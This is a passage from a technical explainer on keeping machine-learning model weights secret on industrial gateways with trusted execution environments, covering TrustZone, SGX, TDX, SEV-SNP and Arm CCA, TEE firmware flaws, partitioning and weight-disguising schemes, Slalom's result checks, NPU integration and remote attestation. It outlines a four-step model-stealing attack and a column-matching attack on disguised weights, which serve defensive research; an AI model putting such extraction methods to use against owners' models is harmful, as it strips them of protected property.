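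AMD's SEV-SNP lets the hypervisor keep its own page tables and checks the result. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, describe a Reverse Map Table that records, for each 4-kilobyte page of physical memory, which guest owns the page and the address where the guest expects to find it. This table doesn't stop the driver's read, but the driver doesn't have the guest's key and gets only ciphertext. On recent processors, a feature called ciphertext hiding withholds the ciphertext too. This prevents a leak that researchers had used to infer what guests were doing: the same data written to the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so they could look for repetitions.

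The table matters for writes and for changes to the page tables. A hypervisor could save an encrypted page of pressure readings from a quiet day and put it back during an overload. It couldn't read the page, but the model would receive old readings and report a healthy compressor. Earlier versions of AMD's design, SEV and SEV-ES, had no defence against this. With SEV-SNP, the hardware blocks direct writes to a guest's page. The hypervisor can still reassign the page or substitute another, but reassignment always clears the mark that shows the guest has accepted the page, so the guest's next access raises an exception. The guest must then stop, because if its software accepts the same address a second time, the hypervisor can switch between the old and new pages at will.

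Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) adds two worlds, realm and root, to TrustZone's two. Protected guests, called realms, run in the realm world, and the monitor moves to the root world. The Granule Protection Table records which world each page belongs to, and only software in the root world can change it. Arm (2021) explains that the processor checks this table after the ordinary page tables. The driver's read fails this check, and the processor raises a Granule Protection Fault before any request goes out to memory. *arm64* (Price, 2025), a series of patches to add realm support to Linux, includes code for the host kernel to handle this fault.

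The table separates realms from the host but not from each other, so firmware called the Realm Management Monitor (RMM) keeps them apart. To give a realm more memory, the hypervisor first transfers a page to the realm world and loses access to it. It then requests a mapping from the RMM, which checks that no other realm is using the page. Software in the secure world can't read realm memory either, so the compressor maker would not have to rely on the gateway vendor's trusted applications to keep the weights secret. It would still have to rely on the monitor in the root world, which can read everything.

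None of these designs guarantees that the protected software keeps running. The host can stop a confidential virtual machine or deny it processor time, and a kernel can keep an enclave from running by never calling it. The plant can therefore always turn off the compressor maker's model. Plant operators usually want that control, but an intruder with the same access can also use it to stop the model's warnings.

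### Access control is not encryption

TrustZone controls access without encrypting external memory. AMD's Secure Memory Encryption (SME), a forerunner of SEV-SNP, encrypts memory with one key for the whole system, and the memory controller decrypts the data for any software that reads it, as Asad and colleagues explain. SME therefore would not stop the malicious driver, but it does help against someone who removes a memory module or listens to the connection between the module and the processor.

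TrustZone's TZASC, by contrast, sits inside the processor chip, on the path that software must use to reach external memory. An attacker holding the device can bypass it by connecting directly to that memory, where the weights are unencrypted. Arm warns that off-chip memory is easier to read and modify, and advises designers to decide which assets need to stay on the chip. On-chip memory has ample room for a decryption key but not for the weights of most models. A microcontroller is less exposed to this attack if its secure code and data fit entirely in its internal memory.

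SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP and CCA combine access control with memory encryption. For CCA, Arm requires external memory to be encrypted with a separate key, or an address-space-specific variation of the key, for each world. Checks for tampering with the encrypted data are optional. Some makers of Arm modules add memory encryption to TrustZone, but this is a feature of the particular chip, so a buyer can't tell from the word "TrustZone" on a data sheet whether a module has it.

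Encryption makes copying the weights from a memory chip much harder, but an attacker with physical access, including the device's owner, can still place a memory interposer between the processor and memory to record or replay encrypted data. AMD's threat model excludes this attack. Asad and colleagues observe that a cloud customer distrusts the hosting company to run the hypervisor but trusts it not to attack the hardware. The compressor maker would likewise have to trust the plant not to attack the hardware.

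### Which gateways have which TEE?

As of late 2026, the best protection is mostly on machines too large for a cabinet beside a compressor.

| Gateway class | TEE | External memory encrypted? |
|---|---|---|
| Microcontroller | TrustZone-M on many Cortex-M33, M55 and M85 chips | Not by TrustZone-M; secure data can often stay on the chip |
| Arm module, including NVIDIA Jetson Orin and IGX Orin | TrustZone, often with OP-TEE | Not by TrustZone; some chips add it |
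| Industrial PC with a recent Intel Core processor | No SGX or TDX | On some models, with one key for all software |
| Industrial PC with a suitable Xeon | SGX on supported models | Yes |
| On-site server | SGX or TDX on supported Xeons; SEV-SNP on AMD EPYC from the third generation | Yes |

Buyers are most likely to make mistakes with industrial PCs, because many secure gateway designs date from the years when ordinary Intel processors had SGX. Intel introduced SGX in 2015 and began removing it from client processors with the 11th generation of Core. HardenedVault's *Intel SGX deprecation review* (2022) reports that the 12th generation dropped it from workstations, desktops, laptops and embedded platforms. The removal was uneven, since Intel's security advisory on a later SGX flaw still lists an 11th-generation Core family among the affected products. In its list of processors that currently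 support SGX, Intel directs buyers to Xeon. An old industrial PC may therefore have a TEE that its replacement lacks, and software that depends on an enclave won't run on the new machine without changes.

TDX requires a server processor. *Azure Intel® TDX confidential VMs momentum* (simranparkhe, 2025) announced a preview in November 2025 of Microsoft cloud machines that use TDX on 5th-generation Xeons. A plant can buy servers with the same processors and run confidential virtual machines in its own equipment room, as long as the firmware, hypervisor and guest also support TDX. The compressor's sensor data would then have to travel there over the plant network, which is fine for predictions that look weeks ahead.

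Arm CCA would suit gateways well, because many already use Arm processors, but it has only begun to reach customers. Microsoft announced in November 2025 that its Cobalt 200 server processor implements CCA and encrypts memory by default. Microsoft (2026) says customers got an early-access preview of Cobalt 200 virtual machines at its 2026 Build conference. Cobalt 200 runs in Microsoft's cloud, so a plant can't install it on site. Software support is also recent. Price's patches for running realms under Linux were in their twelfth round of review in December 2025. Abdollahi and colleagues expect CCA to reach edge devices as well as servers, but they had to test their system on prototypes of CCA.

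NVIDIA's Jetson Orin modules, which many machine-vision systems use, support OP-TEE in TrustZone's secure world. The IGX Orin platform for industrial and medical equipment uses the same family of chips. Some IGX systems also have a separate graphics card, whose memory TrustZone doesn't protect. The newer Jetson Thor and IGX Thor have Armv9 cores, the generation for which Arm designed CCA. Armv9 cores alone don't provide realms, which also need the right processor extension, encrypted external memory and an RMM in the firmware. Anyone who plans to rely on realms should confirm with NVIDIA that the specific module and software release support them.

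A company can also build a gateway around a TEE from the start. Microsoft, Arm and the Dutch manufacturer Scalys did this with the TrustBox Edge 201, a tamper-resistant gateway for confidential applications that appeared in about 2021. Microsoft said at the time that such devices are under constant threat of physical access, so their designers tend to avoid hypervisors and container software in the trusted part. This makes the TCB smaller, but developers have to do more work for each type of hardware.

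### Flaws in the trusted code

A software attacker who can't get past the hardware checks can still look for a mistake in the code on the protected side, which is the main way into a TEE without physical access. Every call from Linux to the secure world carries values that Linux chose, such as a memory address or the length of a message. If the receiving code handles one of them wrongly, the attacker may be able to run instructions in the secure world. The TZASC then lets those instructions read the weights, because the request comes from secure software.

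A small programming error can undermine this protection. In June 2021, NVIDIA disclosed CVE-2021-34372, a flaw in Trusty, the secure-world operating system that Jetson modules used at the time. When Trusty calculated how much memory to reserve for an incoming message, a large enough value made the result wrap around to a small number. Trusty then reserved too little space, and the message overwrote the memory beyond that space. NVIDIA warned that an attacker might be able to gain privileges and obtain secret information.

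OP-TEE has had such errors even though it is open source and outsiders can inspect it. Versions 3.20 and 3.21 verify a trusted application's signature to keep unauthorised code out, but they could release the same block of memory twice if memory ran out halfway through preparing the key for this check (CVE-2023-41325). Errors of this type can let an attacker corrupt other data in the secure world. The developers fixed this one in version 3.22.

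Another OP-TEE flaw, disclosed in July 2025, required no memory corruption (CVE-2025-46733). OP-TEE relies on an ordinary Linux program, tee-supplicant, to store its files. An attacker with root can replace this program with one that returns unexpected error codes. OP-TEE 4.5.0 passed these codes on to trusted applications, which crashed. These could include the firmware TPM, which records what software the device loaded at start-up. After a crash, the TPM restarted with an empty record, which the attacker could fill with false entries. The attacker could not use this flaw to read the weights directly, but a server that relied on the record might give the attacker the key to them.

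The server designs also depend on firmware. Asad and colleagues report that researchers combined several firmware flaws to extract the secret from which first-generation SEV-SNP processors derive their signing keys. With that secret, they could forge attestation reports for those processors. The SGX flaw in Intel's advisory, CVE-2024-36293, was milder. It allowed a local user to cause a denial of service, and Intel fixed it with a microcode update.

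The amount of code gives a rough idea of how many such flaws to expect. In *More Granular, Less Trust*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) put the trusted software for TrustZone at about 500,000 lines for the monitor and 400,000 for OP-TEE. They count 46,000 lines for the TDX module and 33,000 for CCA's RMM. But a confidential virtual machine also contains a guest operating system, which adds at least 25 million lines if it is Linux. Although TDX shuts out the host's kernel, an attacker who takes over the guest's kernel through a network service can read the weights without defeating TDX. The compressor maker can reduce this risk by removing everything the model doesn't need from the guest and accepting only a few kinds of message from outside.

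Updates close known flaws only if they reach the gateway. A fix for secure-world firmware may have to pass from the chip maker to the module maker and then to the gateway manufacturer, each of which tests and signs its own release. An attacker who controls Linux may also try to reinstall an older version. The older version's signature is still valid, so the gateway will accept it unless the chip keeps a record of the oldest version it may load.

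## How is a neural network fitted into a trusted execution environment?

A TEE can protect the compressor maker's weights only if they stay inside it while the model runs. But protected memory is often smaller than the model, and the accelerator is usually outside the TEE, so a model that runs entirely inside has to use ordinary processor cores. Designers have tried (1) keeping only part of the model in the TEE, (2) doing the heavy arithmetic outside the TEE and checking the results, and (3) extending the TEE to cover the accelerator.

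### How much doesn't fit

A typical TrustZone device has 10 to 32 megabytes of secure memory, according to *ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues). The hardware would allow more, but device makers keep it small because they reserve it at start-up and Linux can't use it afterwards. *InferONNX* (Papafragkaki and Vasiliadis) used the first version of SGX, which limits an enclave to 128 megabytes, of which about 100 are usable. The table compares these limits with the sizes of image classifiers from the two papers' tests and two language models from *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), with each weight rounded to 8 bits.

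| Memory or model | Size |
|---|---|
| Typical TrustZone secure memory | 10–32 MB |
| Usable memory in a first-version SGX enclave | about 100 MB |
| SqueezeNet 1.0, a very small image classifier | 4.8 MB |
| MobileNet V2, a small image classifier | 13.5 MB |
| EfficientNet V2, a larger image classifier | 451 MB |
| TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion weights | 1.0 GB |
| Llama 3 with 8 billion weights | 7.9 GB |

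Running a model takes more enclave memory than its file size, because the enclave must also hold the intermediate results and the software that runs the model. In Papafragkaki and Vasiliadis's system, that software took up 59 megabytes, which left about 41 megabytes for the model. Even SqueezeNet, a small network, had to run in three pieces.

One system splits a model into consecutive pieces, stores them encrypted on disk, and loads, decrypts and runs them one after another inside an SGX enclave, so no readable weights leave it. Without this splitting, SGX has to move memory pages in and out of the enclave and encrypt them each time, which made EfficientNet V2 run 3.65 times slower than it did outside SGX. Running the larger models in pieces was 2.6 to 4 times as fast as loading them whole from disk. The test machine had a Core i7-7700, an older desktop processor, so the results apply best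 to industrial PCs of the same age.

Splitting the model into pieces still leaves it without the accelerator. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) gives a slowdown of up to 50 times for a model that runs wholly inside a TEE. That figure comes from *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018), which compared an SGX enclave with a graphics card, so it reflects the speed of the card as much as the overhead of the TEE. The accelerator made less difference on the Rockchip processor that Wang and colleagues used. With Llama 3, its NPU processed a prompt 12.5 times as fast as the processor cores did, but generated the answer only 1.3 times as fast, because producing one word fragment at a time leaves much of the NPU idle. On the cores alone, processing a prompt of 512 fragments took 164 seconds.

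### Hiding some of the layers

A neural network is a chain of layers. Most of the computation happens in linear layers, which multiply their input by a matrix of weights. The non-linear steps between them, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, take little computation. If only some layers contain secrets, the TEE could run those and leave the rest to the accelerator.

*DarkneTZ* (Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2020) puts a network's last layers, which reveal the most about the training data, in TrustZone. Someone who can inspect those layers may be able to tell whether a particular record was in the training set, an attack called membership inference. In the compressor example, that could reveal that a certain customer had a valve failure. DarkneTZ reduces this risk, but anyone who controls Linux can still read the layers outside TrustZone.

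Other researchers hid the first layers, the largest 1 percent of the weights, or a random fifth of the layers. Another scheme, ShadowNet, kept the non-linear steps in the TEE and disguised the linear layers outside it. These researchers all assumed that the exposed part would help a thief little more than the model's answers would.

Zhang and colleagues tested that assumption with an attacker who also had a public pretrained model. Developers often start from such a model and fine-tune it, which means that they continue its training on their own data. Most of the resulting weights stay close to the public ones. The attack has four steps:

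1. The attacker works out the network's architecture from the exposed layers and the model's answers, and finds a public model with the same or an equivalent architecture.
2. The attacker copies the exposed weights out of ordinary memory into the public model. The public weights stay in place wherever the TEE hides the real ones.
3. The attacker sends the device a small number of inputs, fewer than 1 percent of the number of training examples, and records the answers.
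4. The attacker trains the assembled model on those inputs and answers until it imitates the original.

The researchers ran this attack on one scheme of each type, including DarkneTZ. The stolen copies were 3.76 to 3.92 times as accurate as copies made when the TEE hid the whole model, compared with 4.24 times when nothing was protected. Partitioning therefore removed only about 10 to 15 percent of the advantage that the thief got from seeing every weight. Partitioning worked better against membership inference, which was 1.16 to 1.28 times as accurate as against a fully hidden model, compared with 1.36 times for an unprotected one.

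Hiding more layers helped, but the number needed varied so much between models and datasets that the researchers found no setting that was both fast and safe in general. They attributed this to developers training the model on private data before deciding which layers to hide. By then, they argued, training had spread private information through the whole network.

TEESlice divides the model before training, keeping a public model unchanged as the backbone and attaching small private slices to it. Only the slices need to be in the TEE, because only they learn from the private data and anyone can already download the backbone. To keep the slices small, training starts with large ones and shrinks them as long as accuracy holds up. In the tests, TEESlice was as hard to steal from as a fully hidden model, with less than a tenth of the overhead of the earlier schemes and no measurable loss of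 accuracy.

TEESlice requires a suitable public model and new training, so it can't protect a finished model as it stands. Its security target also assumes that the device reveals only a label, such as "cat". That was true of all 24 phone apps the researchers checked, but a compressor model that predicts 1,340 remaining hours reveals more with each answer, which helps an attacker copy it through queries alone. Oesch and colleagues conclude that designers should partition a model according to what is secret and what the attacker already knows, instead of hiding the layers that add the least overhead.

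### Disguising the weights outside

Later work has mostly tried to make the exposed weights useless to a thief. The TEE, or the model's owner in advance, scrambles each weight matrix before the accelerator gets it. The accelerator multiplies with the scrambled matrix, and the TEE unscrambles the result. Unscrambling must take much less computation than the multiplication, or there is little benefit in using the accelerator. Designers therefore tend to use simple scrambling methods, such as shuffling a matrix's columns and multiplying each one by a secret number.

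A public model is often enough to undo these disguises too. Suppose one column of the public matrix is (3, 4), and fine-tuning changed it to (3.1, 4). The owner multiplies it by a secret 7, so the accelerator gets (21.7, 28). Drawn as arrows, the public and scrambled columns point less than one degree apart. An attacker can match each scrambled column to the public column with the nearest direction, which undoes the shuffling. The ratio of their lengths then gives a rough estimate of the secret number. Real columns have hundreds or thousands of entries, which makes accidental matches very unlikely.

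The ArrowMatch attack used this kind of matching against language models. Its inventors also proposed a defence, ArrowCloak, which hides the directions. They argued that undoing it would mean solving Learning with Errors, a problem that some modern encryption relies on, but *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) broke the defence by exploiting low-rank structure, the regularity that appears when many columns are mixtures of a few underlying ones. The new attack needs no queries to the model, no secrets from the TEE and no training data.

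*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) treats the common disguises as one algebraic family. It derives a general form that covers any combination of them and presents a systematic attack on that form. It also adds two new kinds of disguise to close the gaps. These date from September 2026, so other researchers have had little time to attack them.

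*TensorShield* (2025) protects only the groups of weights that matter most to an attacker. *MirageNet* (2026) rebuilds an image model's filters from random ones and mixes in fakes, while the TEE stores the information needed to combine them. *Amulet* (2025) has the strongest guarantee, a proof that the disguised weights reveal nothing about the originals. It needs the TEE only before and after each prediction, and takes up to 4.8 times as long as an unprotected model on the same GPU. That is far better than a 50-fold slowdown, but it still loses much of the GPU's speed advantage.

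Disguises are also poorly suited to small accelerators. To save memory and time, these devices usually run quantised models, whose weights are rounded to 8 bits or fewer. Wang and colleagues note that most disguising schemes don't work with quantisation unless the owner trains the model specially for it.

### Checking the accelerator's arithmetic

Slalom lets the TEE use an accelerator whose results may be wrong. The enclave itself performs the non-linear steps, which make up only about 1.5 percent of the computation in VGG16, a large image classifier. It sends the matrix multiplications to a GPU and checks each result with a method Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977.

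Suppose the GPU returns a matrix C as the product of A and B. To check it, the enclave picks a random vector r and compares A(Br) with Cr. If C is correct, the two always match.

Take a small case. A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Let r be (1, 2):

- Br is (5 + 12, 7 + 16), or (17, 23).
- A(Br) is (17 + 46, 51 + 92), or (63, 143).
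- Cr is (19 + 44, 43 + 100), also (63, 143), so the enclave accepts the answer.

Suppose the GPU returns 51 in place of 50. Cr becomes (63, 145), which doesn't match, so the enclave rejects the product. If r had been (1, 0), the check would have multiplied the wrong entry by zero and missed the error. The enclave misses this error half the time if it chooses each entry of r from only 0 and 1, and once in a thousand times if it chooses from a thousand values. In general, the chance of accepting a wrong product is at most 1/|S|, where |S| is the number of values available for each entry. Repeating the check k times with fresh random vectors lowers the limit to 1/|S|^k. The enclave must keep r secret until the GPU returns the product, because the GPU could otherwise return an error that r cancels out.

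For n-by-n matrices, the check takes 3n² multiplications, while computing the product the ordinary way takes n³. For 2-by-2 matrices, the check takes 12 multiplications, which is more than the 8 needed to compute the product. For 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, the check takes 3 million multiplications, while computing the product takes a billion.

Slalom further reduces the computation needed for the check. The weights W don't change between predictions, so the enclave can choose a secret r once, then compute and store Wr. To check a layer with input x and output y, it compares y·r with x·(Wr), which takes one multiplication for each number in the input and output. The enclave no longer needs the weights for the check, so VGG16's memory footprint falls from 550 to 36 megabytes. The check requires exact arithmetic, so Slalom rounds the weights and inputs to whole numbers and calculates modulo the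 prime 2²⁴ − 3. The rounding reduced accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

The enclave can also hide the data from the GPU by adding a random mask m to an input x before sending it. The GPU returns (x + m)W, which equals xW + mW, and the enclave subtracts mW, which it calculated beforehand. The enclave can use each mask only once, so it has to prepare new ones while the device is idle. Compared with running everything in SGX, Slalom handled 6 to 20 times as many predictions per second with checks alone, and 4 to 11 times as many with checks and masks.

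None of this hides the weights, because the GPU needs W to multiply by it. Masking W in the same way would be too slow. If the enclave sent W + M, it would have to remove an extra term, xM, from the GPU's result. Since x is new each time, the enclave can't calculate xM in advance, and computing it on the spot takes as long as the original multiplication. The schemes that disguise weights avoid this extra computation by using masks with a simple structure, and the attacks on them exploit that structure.

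Tramèr and Boneh's comparison of methods lists Slalom as giving no model privacy against the server that owns the GPU. They designed Slalom for cloud services, where the server may own the model anyway and the customer wants correct answers and wants its data kept private. Some later papers have missed the lack of model privacy, including one by Papafragkaki and Vasiliadis that describes Slalom as keeping the model confidential.

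On a gateway, Slalom would protect the results and the readings. For example, its check would have caught the wrong matrix products caused by the Rowhammer attack on NVIDIA's math library.

### Bringing the accelerator inside

If the TEE includes the accelerator, the weights don't have to be disguised and the computation doesn't have to be checked. But the accelerator's driver is hard to fit inside, because it is large, often contains the chip vendor's closed code, and needs a full operating system, which TrustZone's secure world doesn't have. Each early design had a drawback. SecDeep assigned the accelerator to the secure world permanently, so ordinary programs couldn't use it. GPUReplay could repeat only jobs that its designers had recorded in advance. StrongBox shared a GPU between the secure and normal worlds but needed changes to the secure monitor.

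ASGARD, which Moon and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, runs the model in a protected virtual machine (guest) instead of the secure world. It runs on the Rockchip RK3588S, an Arm processor with a built-in NPU, and builds on protected KVM (pKVM), which splits the Linux hypervisor in two. A small trusted part decides which guest may use each page of memory. The larger part stays in the Linux kernel and handles routine management, but cannot read protected guests' memory. The model's guest contains a stripped-down Linux and Rockchip's unmodified NPU driver.

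The trusted part takes control of the guests' page tables, the IOMMUs and the NPU's reset switch before the ordinary Linux system can interfere. When a guest requests the NPU, the trusted part gives only that guest access to the NPU's controls and sets the IOMMUs so that no other device can reach the guest's memory. Linux can take the NPU back at any time, but the trusted part resets it before anyone else can use it, which clears any leftover weights.

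MobileNet V1, another small image classifier, ran 2 percent slower under ASGARD than without protection, and 4.3 times as fast as under a simulated version of ShadowNet. Models with operations that the NPU doesn't support slowed more at first, because each one interrupts the guest and passes control to Linux and back. One small language model slowed by 34 percent. Grouping these operations reduced the handovers from 38 to 20 and the slowdown to about 3 percent.

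ASGARD adds about 2,200 lines of code to a trusted hypervisor of 12,000. The trusted computing base (TCB) also includes the guest, as well as TrustZone's secure world and monitor. ASGARD cuts the guest's image from 28 to 17.4 megabytes, but the image still includes a Linux kernel. The gateway must not start a kernel the plant has built itself, because pKVM's trusted part comes in the same file as the ordinary Linux kernel.

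Wang and colleagues' system, TZ-LLM, runs language models in TrustZone itself. It takes memory from Linux when someone sends a prompt and returns it afterwards. TrustZone's filter can protect only unbroken stretches of memory, so Linux first has to move other data out of the way. The secure world then has to load the encrypted weights from storage and decrypt them. On the test device, a small Orange Pi 5 Plus computer with an RK3588 processor and 16 gigabytes of memory, this preparation added 11.6 seconds for the largest model in a simple design. Because a language model uses its layers in a fixed order, TZ-LLM can hide much of the delay by loading and decrypting later layers while earlier ones are computing.

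The researchers also split the NPU driver. The original depends on an estimated 60,000 lines of Linux code. Scheduling and power management stay in Linux, while about 1,000 lines in the secure world start the model's jobs. The secure part takes over the NPU in a fixed order:

1. It cuts Linux off from the NPU's controls and redirects the NPU's interrupts to the secure world.
2. It waits for any job that Linux has already started to finish.
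3. It gives the NPU access to the secure memory.

If the third step came before the second, a job from Linux could copy the weights into ordinary memory.

TZ-LLM took on average 5 to 28 percent longer to produce the first word fragment than an unprotected system that also loaded its weights from storage, and up to 8.5 times as long as one that kept its weights permanently in memory. After the first fragment, the slowdown was only 1.3 to 4.9 percent. A gateway that makes predictions all day would keep its weights loaded, so the 1.3 to 4.9 percent slowdown matters more.

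TZ-LLM added just over 100 lines of code to the secure operating system, which had about 17,000. The driver runs without operating-system privileges, so a flaw in it doesn't automatically expose other secure programs. But llama.cpp, the open-source program that runs the model, now handles the readable weights inside the secure world. The model's owner must therefore trust it too, including some 1,200 lines added for loading weights.

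Arm CCA should eventually offer this kind of protection as a standard feature. Its first version doesn't let a realm take control of a device such as an NPU, but Arm plans to add this in version 1.1. The research prototypes ACAI and CAGE have already connected accelerators to realms. Ordinary realms also can't share protected memory, so three realms that use the same language model need three copies. CAEC, by Abdollahi and colleagues, lets two or more realms share one copy after their owners have checked each other's attestation reports. This reduced total memory use by 17 to 44 percent, with the largest saving when three realms shared a 1.9-gigabyte model.

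Shared memory also lets realms exchange data without encrypting it, which took up to 209 times fewer processor cycles than exchanging encrypted data. A plant's realm could use shared memory to pass readings to the compressor maker's realm without exposing them to Linux. CAEC's speed tests ran on a Radxa board that imitates realms in software and lacks CCA's memory checks, so real hardware may perform differently. The model ran only on the processor cores.

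| | ASGARD | TZ-LLM | CAEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Rockchip RK3588S | Rockchip RK3588 | CCA simulator; Radxa Rock 5B+ for speed tests |
| Where the model runs | Protected virtual machine with the NPU | TrustZone's secure world with the NPU | Realms that share memory, processor cores only |
| Attackers covered | Linux and its programs | Linux, its programs and other secure applications | Host software and other realms |
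| Slowdown | About 2% for MobileNet V1 | 5–28% to the first word fragment, 1.3–4.9% afterwards | None measured from sharing the model |
| Main additions to the TCB | About 2,200 lines in the hypervisor, plus the guest | About 100 lines in the secure operating system, 1,000 for the driver and 1,200 for loading, plus llama.cpp | 1,825 lines in the RMM, about 6% |

All three designs leave physical attacks and side channels out of their threat models. ASGARD and TZ-LLM expose to Linux when the NPU finishes its jobs, and TZ-LLM also exposes how much memory each group of weights needs. This information may reveal the model's structure, but not its weights.

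### Which approach suits the compressor?

The compressor model may be small enough to avoid the problem. Suppose it has 2 million weights of 8 bits each. It then needs 2 megabytes for its weights, which fit into even 10 megabytes of secure memory. Suppose also that a prediction takes 5 milliseconds on the accelerator. A 50-fold slowdown would stretch it to a quarter of a second, which is still fast enough for a model that estimates valve life once a minute. The compressor maker should then run the whole model in the secure world without the accelerator, which also keeps the accelerator's driver out of the TCB.

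The software that runs the model must also be small. Papafragkaki and Vasiliadis's compact engine takes 46 megabytes, more than a typical secure world has. The maker could instead compile the network directly into the program, which would then not need a general-purpose engine. The maker would also need the gateway vendor's permission to install code in the secure world.

There is little reason to partition this model. The maker trained it on its own failure records, so there may be no public model to serve as TEESlice's backbone, and a DarkneTZ-style split would leave valuable layers readable. Disguising the weights might protect this model better than it protected those in the published tests, because an attacker can't match columns to a public original if none exists. But nobody has shown that such a model is safe from other attacks, and the maker doesn't need the extra speed.

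Slalom's check would give both parties proof that a shared accelerator had computed the predictions correctly, for instance in a warranty dispute. It would not stop the plant from copying the weights.

The choice changes if the maker adds a thermal camera or a language model that explains alarms to technicians. An image model might well be built from a public one, which would make TEESlice a reasonable option. Otherwise, the accelerator has to be inside the trusted boundary, and ASGARD and TZ-LLM show that small Arm computers can do this with modest overhead. Both are research prototypes, so the maker would have to maintain the trusted software itself and control which firmware the gateway accepts.

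Neither prototype encrypts the weights in memory, so the plant could still read them from the memory chips. Some processors could prevent this by keeping a 2-megabyte model in on-chip memory.

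## How does a device prove its state before it receives a model?

The compressor maker can design a good TEE for its weights and still lose them by sending them to the wrong software. Its server receives only network messages from the gateway, and if the plant has replaced the gateway's trusted program, the gateway can still send the messages an untouched one would. Before the maker sends the key that decrypts the model, it needs evidence of what the gateway has loaded, signed with a key that the plant can't use.

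### Secure boot and measured boot

Secure boot is a chain of signature checks that starts at the root of trust and runs from the firmware through the boot loader to the kernel. The device does not run any stage that lacks a valid signature. Industrial PCs usually do this with UEFI, the standard PC firmware, which stores the certificates of approved signers. It also stores a deny list, which NSA's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025) describes as a collection of certificates and hashes for untrusted start-up programs. A hash is a short value computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.

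Secure boot helps protect the plant from malware that replaces the kernel, but it gives the compressor maker no evidence of the device's state. The plant can usually switch it off in the firmware settings, and according to Arrow's *Secure Boot Certificates Expire in June 2026*, many embedded Windows devices have always run without it.

In measured boot, each stage hashes the next one and records the hash before starting it. Measured boot doesn't block anything, so an altered kernel runs normally, but its hash is in the record. A device can also use secure boot, and the record then shows whether it was on.

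The altered kernel must not be able to edit the record afterwards. PCs therefore keep it in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security processor that typically has 24 registers for measurements, called platform configuration registers (PCRs). Software can't write a value of its choice to a register. It can only "extend" the register, as Haab (2025), in *Trusted Platform Module (TPM)*, explains, and the TPM then calculates:

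**new value = H(old value followed by the hash of the component)**

H is a hash function such as SHA-256. The registers that record the start-up software reset only when the device restarts.

As a toy example with two-digit numbers, suppose H divides its input by 97 and keeps the remainder. The register starts at 00, the boot loader's hash is 12, and the kernel's is 34. An attacker then alters the boot loader, which changes its hash to 58.

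| Component measured | Original boot loader | Altered boot loader |
|---|---|---|
| Boot loader | H(0012) = 12 | H(0058) = 58 |
| Kernel | H(1234) = 70 | H(5834) = 14 |

The kernel is the same in both cases, but the final value changes from 70 to 14. In the toy version, the attacker could hide the change by extending the register once more with 28, because H(1428) is 70. With SHA-256, finding such a number would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, far more than any computer could make.

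One register may combine thousands of measurements, so nobody can tell from its final value which files the device loaded. The device therefore keeps a log of every component and its hash. *RFC 9683* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay) describes how a remote server checks the log of a router or similar device. The server requests the log and a quote, which is a copy of the register values signed with a key that never leaves the TPM. It then recalculates the register values from the log. If an attacker has deleted or changed an entry, the result doesn't match the quote. If it does match, the server compares each hash in the log with a list of hashes for approved software.

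Many small gateways have no TPM chip and instead run a firmware TPM, which is a program in a protected part of the processor. Trusted Firmware-A's *Interaction between Measured Boot and an fTPM (PoC)* describes an Arm example in which a service in the secure world fetches the start-up log and extends the registers. This saves a chip but makes the record depend on the secure world's software, which is why the OP-TEE flaw from July 2025 was serious.

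### Who checks the evidence?

*RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues) describes RATS, a common architecture for attestation from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body. Its example uses include the compressor maker's problem, in which a manufacturer wants to keep a machine-learning model secret from others, possibly including the customer who bought the device.

| RATS term | Meaning | In the compressor example |
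|---|---|---|
| Attester | The device that produces evidence about itself | The gateway |
| Evidence | Claims about what the device has loaded | The log and the signed register values |
| Endorsement | A statement that vouches for the device's ability to measure and sign | A certificate from the chip's manufacturer |
| Reference values | Values to compare the evidence with | Hashes of the approved firmware, operating system and model program |
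| Verifier | The service that checks the evidence | The compressor maker's attestation server |
| Relying party | The service that acts on the verifier's result | The compressor maker's key server |

The verifier first sends a nonce, an unpredictable number used only once, which the gateway must include in the data it signs. Without a nonce, the plant could save evidence from the untouched gateway, replace the software, and send the saved copy whenever the maker asked for evidence.

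Evidence can reach the verifier in two ways. In the background-check model, the gateway sends it to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier and gets a result back. In the passport model, the gateway sends the evidence to the verifier itself and receives a signed result that it can show to several services. The compressor maker runs both the relying party and the verifier and makes only one decision, so a background check is simpler. A passport would make more sense if the plant's network and the integrator's maintenance service also wanted proof of the gateway's state, because they would need to trust only the verifier's signature and wouldn't have to understand the evidence formats of different chips.

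An endorsement proves only that the evidence comes from a genuine device of a certain make. If the compressor maker accepted every such device, a rival could buy an identical gateway, install the approved software and request the model. The compressor maker should therefore record each gateway's public key before delivery and release the model only to gateways on that list. Birkholz and colleagues note that a verifier's owner may want to trust only devices on its own premises, because physical possession makes many attacks possible. The compressor maker can't do this, since all its gateways are on customers' premises.

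If the log sent as evidence also covers the plant's own programs, the maker learns which versions the plant runs, and anyone who intercepts the log learns which outdated firmware to attack. The plant can ask the maker to measure only software that could affect the model and to encrypt the connection.

### From encrypted file to loaded model

Suppose the model runs in TrustZone's secure world, on the processor cores. The maker could release it as follows:

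1. Before delivery, the maker encrypts the model file, installs it on the gateway and records the gateway's public attestation key. The key to the file stays on the maker's server.
2. At the plant, the gateway starts up and measures its firmware, the secure world's operating system and the trusted program that will run the model.
3. The trusted program creates a fresh pair of keys, keeps the private key in secure memory and asks the server for the model key. The server replies with a nonce.
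4. The gateway returns signed evidence that covers the measurements, the nonce and the hash of the fresh public key.
5. The verifier checks the gateway's certificate, the signature and the nonce, then compares the measurements with the reference values.
6. If everything matches, the key server encrypts the model key with the fresh public key and sends it to the gateway.
7. The trusted program decrypts the model key and uses it to decrypt the file. It checks that the maker signed this version of the model, then loads the weights into secure memory.

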